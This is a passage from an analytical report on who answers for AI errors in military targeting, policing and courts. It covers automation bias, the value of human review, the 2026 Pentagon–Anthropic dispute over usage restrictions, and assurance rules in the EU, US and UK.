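This reply does not close the gap completely. Suppose the tests were thorough, the army kept to the tested conditions, and the software still flagged a bus as a target. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, just as nobody may be at fault when a well-maintained tyre bursts. Somebody can still have a duty to explain the strike and compensate the families, but only if the government has assigned that duty. The reply also depends on knowing how much evidence is enough, and military rules set no minimum standard.

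Sparrow's sixth step is also open to question. Artillery shells sometimes go astray through no one's fault, yet few people conclude that all artillery is unjust.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes the opposite problem, in which somebody is blamed, but it is the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

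One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut, and early accounts blamed them for the accident. They had made mistakes, but other people had designed the panel that misled them.

The sub-postmasters whom the Post Office prosecuted over Horizon also fit Elish's description. They were closest to the false figures but could not inspect or correct the software. But operators do not always take the blame. After a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado, US Central Command said the crew had followed procedures. That spared the crew blame but did not identify anyone else who should answer for the two deaths.

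GovInsider's *AI for the frontline must be validated, not just deployed* reports two views from a security conference in Singapore. April Chin, co-chief executive of the assurance company Resaro, said that the operational decision-maker must own a decision made with AI, and needs confidence in the system to do so. Daniel Seet, a deputy commissioner of Singapore's civil defence force, said that public safety agencies cannot outsource responsibility to an algorithm. Seet's view protects operators more because it makes the whole organisation responsible. Under Chin's view, an operator who had good reason to trust a system could still have to answer for it if other people had tested it badly.

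### Does a human in the loop make a system safe?

Officials often respond to worries about AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. They said this about Agent Network, as did several people after the strike on the school in Minab. Whether having a person decide makes a system safer depends on how often that person notices a wrong output.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, parts of which were hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described either source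 as extensively tested or still being tested, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

The cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often than the public and were less prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

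Skill at the task could also explain the difference between the groups. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The public also did the experiment in 2022, three years before the cadets. And the cadets were students working on a survey, so the results may not carry over to tired officers in a war.

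Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. But the researchers randomised the description separately from whether the advice was right, so "extensively tested" advice was no more likely to be correct. The cadets believed a description they could not check, and in real use a supplier's unsupported claim about testing could mislead them in the same way.

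In an earlier experiment with the same task and 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) found that people with a little knowledge of AI were more prone to automation bias than those who knew a lot, so a short training course may not be enough.

Experts doing their own jobs seem to resist automation bias better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. In three others, experts did tasks that matched their real work, and the bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on suitable tasks. Still, the Michigan analyst who picked out Williams and the supervisor who approved the match were both doing their own jobs.

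Better software can also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An army therefore cannot assume that an operator who caught most of an old system's mistakes will catch the same share of a new one's.

People can also reject correct output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

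### What a useful check needs

A reviewer who stops wrong flags will also reject some correct ones. Suppose software flags 1,000 objects as launchers, and 100 of the flags are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong flags and rejects 5% of the correct ones will stop 80 errors and reject 45 real launchers. If only ten of the flags are wrong, the same reviewer will stop eight errors and reject about 50 real launchers.

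More generally, let e be the share of flags that are wrong, c the share of wrong flags that the reviewer catches, and r the share of right flags that the reviewer rejects. If acting on a wrong flag does harm H and rejecting a right one does harm M, the check does more good than harm when

e × c × H > (1 − e) × r × M

When 10% of flags are wrong, this reviewer is useful even if losing a launcher is somewhat worse than a mistaken strike. When 1% are wrong, the reviewer is useful only if a mistaken strike is at least six times as bad as losing a launcher. A strike on a bus full of people may well be that bad, but nobody can work out whether the reviewer is useful without knowing the error rate.

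The catch rate, c, depends on several other things. The reviewer needs time to examine the flag, information that reveals the mistake, the skill to recognise it and the authority to stop what happens next. Suppose she has time for half the flags, her information would reveal 60% of the mistakes among them, she recognises 80% of those, and her objection succeeds 90% of the time. She will catch

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 22%

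of the wrong flags. If any of the four figures is zero, she will catch none, however good the others are. A useful check therefore needs:

- Time: an analyst with 200 flags in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, without any breaks.
- Independent information: the reviewer needs something that would look different if the flag were wrong, such as a new picture from another sensor. Williams's whereabouts would have been independent of the video, but the line-up was not.
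- Skill: reviewers need practice on similar cases, and they need to find out afterwards whether they were right.
- Authority: the reviewer must be able to stop the action without damaging her career. If a unit praises operators for the number of targets they approve, few will object.
- A known error rate: this tells the reviewer how much to doubt a flag. It has to come from conditions like today's.

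An organisation can measure the catch rate by planting errors. Airports do this by adding pictures of fake weapons to the X-ray images security staff check. During exercises, an army could mix known buses, labelled as launchers, into its operators' work. By the same calculation as for failure-free trials, catching 29 independent planted errors in a row would show a catch rate above 90%. The planted errors should look like the software's real ones, because catching obvious fakes shows little about whether people would catch real errors.

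The operator controls few of these conditions. Commanders and approving officers decide how many flags she gets, what else she can look at and whether anyone listens to her. She deserves some of the blame if she had time and a clear second picture and still approved the strike on the bus. But if she had ten seconds and only the picture the software had used, she had little chance of preventing the strike, and the people who relied on her check should answer for it.

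### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Suppliers can try to limit their responsibility by restricting how customers use a system. In 2026, such restrictions led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude the American military already used for classified work.

In the Pentagon's January strategy memo, described earlier (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

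In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He argued that today's best models are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and said the department had not taken up an offer of joint research to improve them. His objection to surveillance was instead that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life.

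On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes his justification that Anthropic wanted "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In a memo supporting the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company could disable or alter its model during a military operation. He also complained that its leaders had questioned how the military was using the technology.

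The Pentagon's general concern is reasonable, because an army should not depend on a tool that its supplier can withdraw during a battle, and voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. However, the district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The company also cannot see what the military asks Claude to do, so its limits on use exist only in the contract.

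Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Such a call would be a poor safety check, because the executive who answered would have very little time and no information beyond what the caller provided.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that one of the two designations was unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that the law behind this designation is broader and applies regardless of the supplier's motives. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes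 Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

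### What can a contract assure?

A contract can specify what the Pentagon may do with Claude, but it cannot establish whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets by itself. Neither Amodei's statement nor Hegseth's strategy gives an error rate. Anthropic's restrictions would prohibit two uses, but the company could not tell whether the military was complying.

Contracts can still help prevent errors and establish who should answer for them. A buyer could require the supplier to disclose known weaknesses and test results, give notice before it withdraws a model, and let the buyer test each version and keep a copy. The contract could also specify who must preserve the records after an accident and who compensates the victims.

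A contract cannot remove the buyer's duty to have evidence. If a supplier warns that its model is too unreliable for a task and the Pentagon uses it anyway, the officials who approve that use need their own test results. A supplier that knows its model often fails at a task the contract allows is still responsible for saying so, even if it has banned two other uses.

Changing supplier does not provide the missing evidence either. On 1 May, after the dispute, the Pentagon increased from one to eight the number of companies whose leading AI models it allows on its most highly classified networks. Kane and Chaudhry write that it did not expand its evaluation staff and infrastructure to match. Having eight suppliers makes the military less dependent on any one company's terms, but also gives it more models to test. According to the California court's order, Hegseth had told Anthropic in February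 that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Vendors that raise no concerns may be easier to work with, but that does not show that their models are more reliable.

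## Who checks independently, and does checking earn public trust?

A contract can require a supplier to hand over evidence, but somebody still has to check it. For most police and court systems covered by EU law, the supplier will do this itself. Outside testers are more independent, but they usually see only what their client shows them and cannot stop a deployment. A strict check is a good reason to trust a system more, but it is much less clear whether such checks change public trust.

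### What each checker can see and stop

Suppose a police force wants software that estimates how likely a detained teenager is to reoffend. Several people could check it:

| Checker | What they can see | Who pays | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | The code, training data and its own tests, but little of how officers use the scores | The supplier | The sale, at its own expense |
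| Reviewers inside the force | Local records, complaints and officers' decisions, but often not the training data | The force | Use by that force, if chief officers listen |
| An outside tester | Whatever the contract gives access to | Usually the supplier or the force | Nothing directly |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Usually the public | Use by any force, if the law gives it that power |

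The bias in the Police National Database's face search shows the risk of separating the body that tests a system from the body that can act on the results. The National Physical Laboratory measured the bias but could not stop the searches. The data protection regulator had legal powers over how police use personal data, but it found out about the bias 13 months after ministers did.

A tester that depends on repeat business has a reason not to fail its clients' products. A force can weaken that incentive by fixing the fee in advance and promising to publish the result whatever it is.

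### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes facial recognition at a distance, lie detectors, profiling during investigations, and tools that assess the reliability of evidence or a person's risk of offending. It also includes AI that helps judges interpret facts and law, such as the judgment-drafting software described in *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

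Another page on that site, the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, gives examples from policing. The software that scores detained teenagers is high-risk even though an official makes the final decision. Software that predicts where burglaries will happen is not, because it does not assess a particular person. Programs that enhance blurred images or match the marks on a bullet to a gun do not count as evaluating evidence, so they are normally not high-risk either. These distinctions depend more on the type of task than on the harm an error could do. A wrong bullet match could help convict someone, and an enhanced image could lead a face search to the wrong person.

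The AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses it, according to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A face-matching program that an army uses only for military purposes is therefore exempt, but the Act applies when police use the same program to investigate a burglary.

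A police force that uses a high-risk system will have to:

- assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and send the results to the regulator
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the supplier and regulator if it appears to present a risk
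- keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

Police can leave sensitive operational data out of their reports. When they search recorded footage for the face of a particular suspect or convicted person, they must ask a court or another authority for permission within 48 hours. They do not need permission to initially identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. A search like the one that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit would probably fit this exception.

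The Act also bars police from relying solely on such a search to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. The Detroit detective might have argued that he complied because he also had a line-up, although the line-up added almost no evidence.

### Who checks the supplier in Europe?

Suppliers have to show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, the supplier of a reoffending tool or a judgment-drafting program does this itself, with no outside assessor. The supplier of a facial recognition system can also assess itself if it has fully applied the official European standards or the Commission's equivalent specifications. Otherwise it needs an outside assessment, which the regulator carries out if the system is for police. The regulator may later have to enforce the rules against a system it approved, which could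 make it reluctant to admit a mistake.

In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and Deuber question whether several of the Act's procedures suit AI at all. They argue that because the Act borrows procedures from other product laws, its risk classes do not adequately reflect the risks specific to AI.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the police and court uses described here. A supplier that lawfully sells one copy of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The original Act limited this exemption to August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Until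 then, a supplier might hesitate to fix a fault if the fix would count as a significant change.

Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people affected by a decision also have a right to ask the police force or court for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The teenager could learn that a score had influenced his treatment, but the article does not entitle him to the formula or the test results.

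National and EU laws can restrict the Article 86 right to an explanation, which applies only where EU law does not already provide one. AlgoSoc argues that it therefore matters only when data protection law gives no such right. The 2026 delay does not directly change Article 86. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define these start in December 2027, so people probably cannot rely on it before then.

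### The American rules for high-impact AI

In the United States, the president's budget office sets rules for federal agencies. Its April 2025 memo, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a "principal basis" for important decisions or actions, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*. The memo lists biometric identification as an example.

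According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, federal agencies must test high-impact systems before use, monitor them and arrange human oversight. They must also collect feedback from users and the public and offer a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to document compliance, and must stop using AI that does not comply.

The main exception is that an agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more requirements, but the agency must publish the waiver and report it to the budget office, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the Biden administration's rules also allowed waivers, but that the explicit requirement to disclose them is new. The agency still makes the decision, but outsiders can read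 it and object.

The definition may leave another gap, because an agency could argue that a risk score is only one factor in an officer's decision and so not a principal basis for it. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, agencies must publish their risk determinations, so outsiders may at least be able to challenge that argument.

The new memo also drops several protections listed in Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0 Era Requirements* (2025). The 2024 version required agencies to assess effects on equity and fairness, reduce algorithmic discrimination, notify people harmed by a decision and let people opt out. An agency can now meet the minimum practices without testing for the kind of demographic bias that the National Physical Laboratory found in Britain.

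The memo binds federal agencies, not the city police and county courts that handle most American criminal cases. It would not have applied to the Detroit police or to the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis.

### British guidance and management certificates

Britain relies mainly on guidance and on general laws, such as those on equality and data protection. Its cross-government testing framework encourages departments to evaluate a system throughout its life, but the framework is guidance and has no penalties of its own. The planned facial recognition watchdog would be stronger because it could ask a court to stop a police force.

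The government also wants to improve the companies that check other organisations' AI. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) describes the government's plans for a professional certification scheme and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Certification would help buyers choose an assurer, but it would not oblige anyone to hire one or act on its findings.

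Buyers also need to know what a certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. An auditor might check that a company assesses risks, gives someone responsibility for them, and records and corrects problems.

The certificate supports the claim that a company has a process for finding and managing weaknesses in its products. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for any product, so a certified company could still sell software that usually fails on unfamiliar terrain.

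### The market for assurance in defence and security

The study by Karner and colleagues was a joint project of Imperial College London and CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers reviewed published guidance and conducted 15 interviews with officials and suppliers between August and October 2025.

Researchers found large differences in how organisations assure AI. One interviewee thought the intelligence agencies generally did assurance well, mostly with their own staff. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ has released Bailo, a tool that stores AI models with their documentation and puts each model card through a technical review and a policy review. Interviewees described "pockets of excellence" in defence but called its AI assurance "nascent". Police forces had no standard approach to assurance.

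Each way of organising the checks has drawbacks. In-house reviewers know the organisation and build up expertise, but a team is expensive to establish and may not share its knowledge. Outside companies are available sooner, but buyers struggle to tell which are good, and the buyers' own staff learn less. A shared public laboratory could serve many organisations, but it could become a bottleneck or test models without checking how they work inside a larger system.

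Some of the barriers reinforce one another. Assurance companies often cannot see the training data or learn how the client will use the system. Official guidance uses broad terms such as "safety" without specifying what a particular use requires. Without certification, careful companies find it hard to prove the quality of their work, so buyers have little reason to pay more for it. Small companies may be unable to take on risky projects with uncertain funding.

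Buyers sometimes assume that any system they buy has already been assured. If the supplier expects the buyer to test it, nobody does. Others see assurance as box-ticking or, in one interviewee's words, as "standing still and thinking about the problem".

Fifteen interviews can reveal problems but not how common they are. Many of the participants buy or sell AI or assurance. The study is about how to expand the market, and it does not measure whether systems checked by outsiders fail less often.

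The government's market figures need the same caution. Assurance contributed an estimated £1.01 billion to the British economy in 2024, and the government forecasts that it could contribute £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. Even if the market grows that quickly, it could do so by selling lenient checks.

### How can outsiders review a secret system?

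Armed forces can let reviewers examine a secret system without making it public. Britain already lets approved companies, called List X contractors, work with classified material. The defence company QinetiQ tests equipment at 16 Ministry of Defence sites, so secret equipment does not have to leave government property.

One interviewee proposed that the government set the criteria and thresholds, that suppliers build and test the system against them, and that the government then check the system using its own staff or an outside tester. For the radar software, an independent team could run the final version on secret images at a military site and give the ministry the error rate for each kind of terrain. Keeping the images secret would stop the supplier from training the software on them.

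The ministry could then publish whether the software met a limit set before the test, without revealing which conditions cause it to make errors. It could also publish how many systems outsiders reviewed each year, how many failed, and how many of those went into service anyway. These totals would reveal little to an enemy, but the ministry's 2025 summary of its AI ethics statements included none of them.

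Reviewers with clearance may still be too close to the organisation they review. Karner and colleagues report that police forces cannot describe sensitive needs to the whole market, so they tend to return to the same few vetted companies. A company that depends on the ministry for both clearance and contracts has good reason not to upset it.

Having testers also report to someone outside the defence ministry would help. The Pentagon's test office reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary, and GAO's auditors questioned Pentagon officials and published their findings on responsible AI. Britain could send classified test reports to a parliamentary committee whose members are allowed to read them.

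### Being trusted and deserving trust

People can trust a system too much or too little. British courts trusted Horizon although its figures were sometimes wrong. Checks are useful if they bring trust closer to what the evidence supports, which sometimes means reducing it.

How much passing a review should increase trust in a system depends on how many bad systems would also pass. Suppose 70 out of 100 systems are good enough for their intended use. A lenient reviewer passes 95% of the good systems and 90% of the bad ones. About 71% of the systems that pass will be good, so a pass should barely increase trust. A strict reviewer also passes 95% of the good systems but only 20% of the bad ones, so about 92% of the systems that pass will be good.

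The public cannot tell a careful reviewer from a lax one by looking at a list of approved systems. Publishing which systems failed review would help, though a high failure rate could also mean that the reviewer is rejecting good systems. A better test would be to include systems with known faults among those under review, without telling reviewers which ones they are, and count how many of the faults they find.

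### What the Home Office survey shows

The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) reports a national survey in which two in three people supported police use of facial recognition. Many also worried about misuse and false identification.

People can support the technology without trusting the police to use it well. Some might want police to catch more rapists but doubt their claims about accuracy, while others might accept that the software is accurate but object to the police scanning crowds. A national average is also a poor guide to the views of the people at highest risk of error, such as Black women, for whom the database search returned more false matches.

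The survey cannot show how the test results showing that bias affected people's views, because they answered before the results were public. The government published both on 4 December 2025. The Home Office could ask a new sample the same questions, but any change in the answers might also reflect other events, such as a well-publicised arrest.

Disclosure may do little for trust if people cannot use what officials disclose. The Home Office gives the example of someone in Croydon who wants to understand the legal basis for live facial recognition on their high street. That person would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the local force's policies and assessments. The Home Office concluded that the current rules do not consistently give the public confidence that police will use the technology responsibly.

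### Do checks change public trust?

Many people expect checking to earn public trust. The Federation of American Scientists writes that federal guidance on safeguards such as risk assessments plays "an outsized role" in building trust in government AI. Interviewees told Karner and colleagues that AI failures could cause an irreversible loss of public trust. Both claims are causal, and a single survey or set of interviews cannot establish them.

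Individual failures are also hard to interpret. The invented football match was only one of West Midlands Police's mistakes over the Maccabi Tel Aviv ban, so the case cannot show how much the AI error itself damaged community relations.

The aircraft-recognition experiment by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to testing cause and effect because it randomly assigned the label "extensively tested". The label swayed the cadets but hardly affected the public, which suggests that announcing a test may not be enough to persuade ordinary people. However, the experiment measured whether people took advice in a short task, not whether they trusted a police force or an army.

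Researchers could test more directly how audits affect public trust by randomly assigning people to read one of four accounts of the same facial recognition system. One account would not mention an audit, one would say the system passed an audit, and two would say an audit found a serious fault, which the police either fixed or ignored. If about two in three people in one group trusted the police to use the system, detecting a five-percentage-point difference between that group and another would take roughly 1,400 people per group.

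A police force could run a similar comparison in real life by publishing audits in some randomly chosen areas a year before others and surveying residents in both groups of areas. This would take longer, but it would include people who hear about the audit only from neighbours or the news.

Both studies should check whether trust falls when an audit finds a serious fault that the police have not fixed. If trust rises regardless of what the audit finds, the audits are reassuring people without helping them tell good systems from bad ones.
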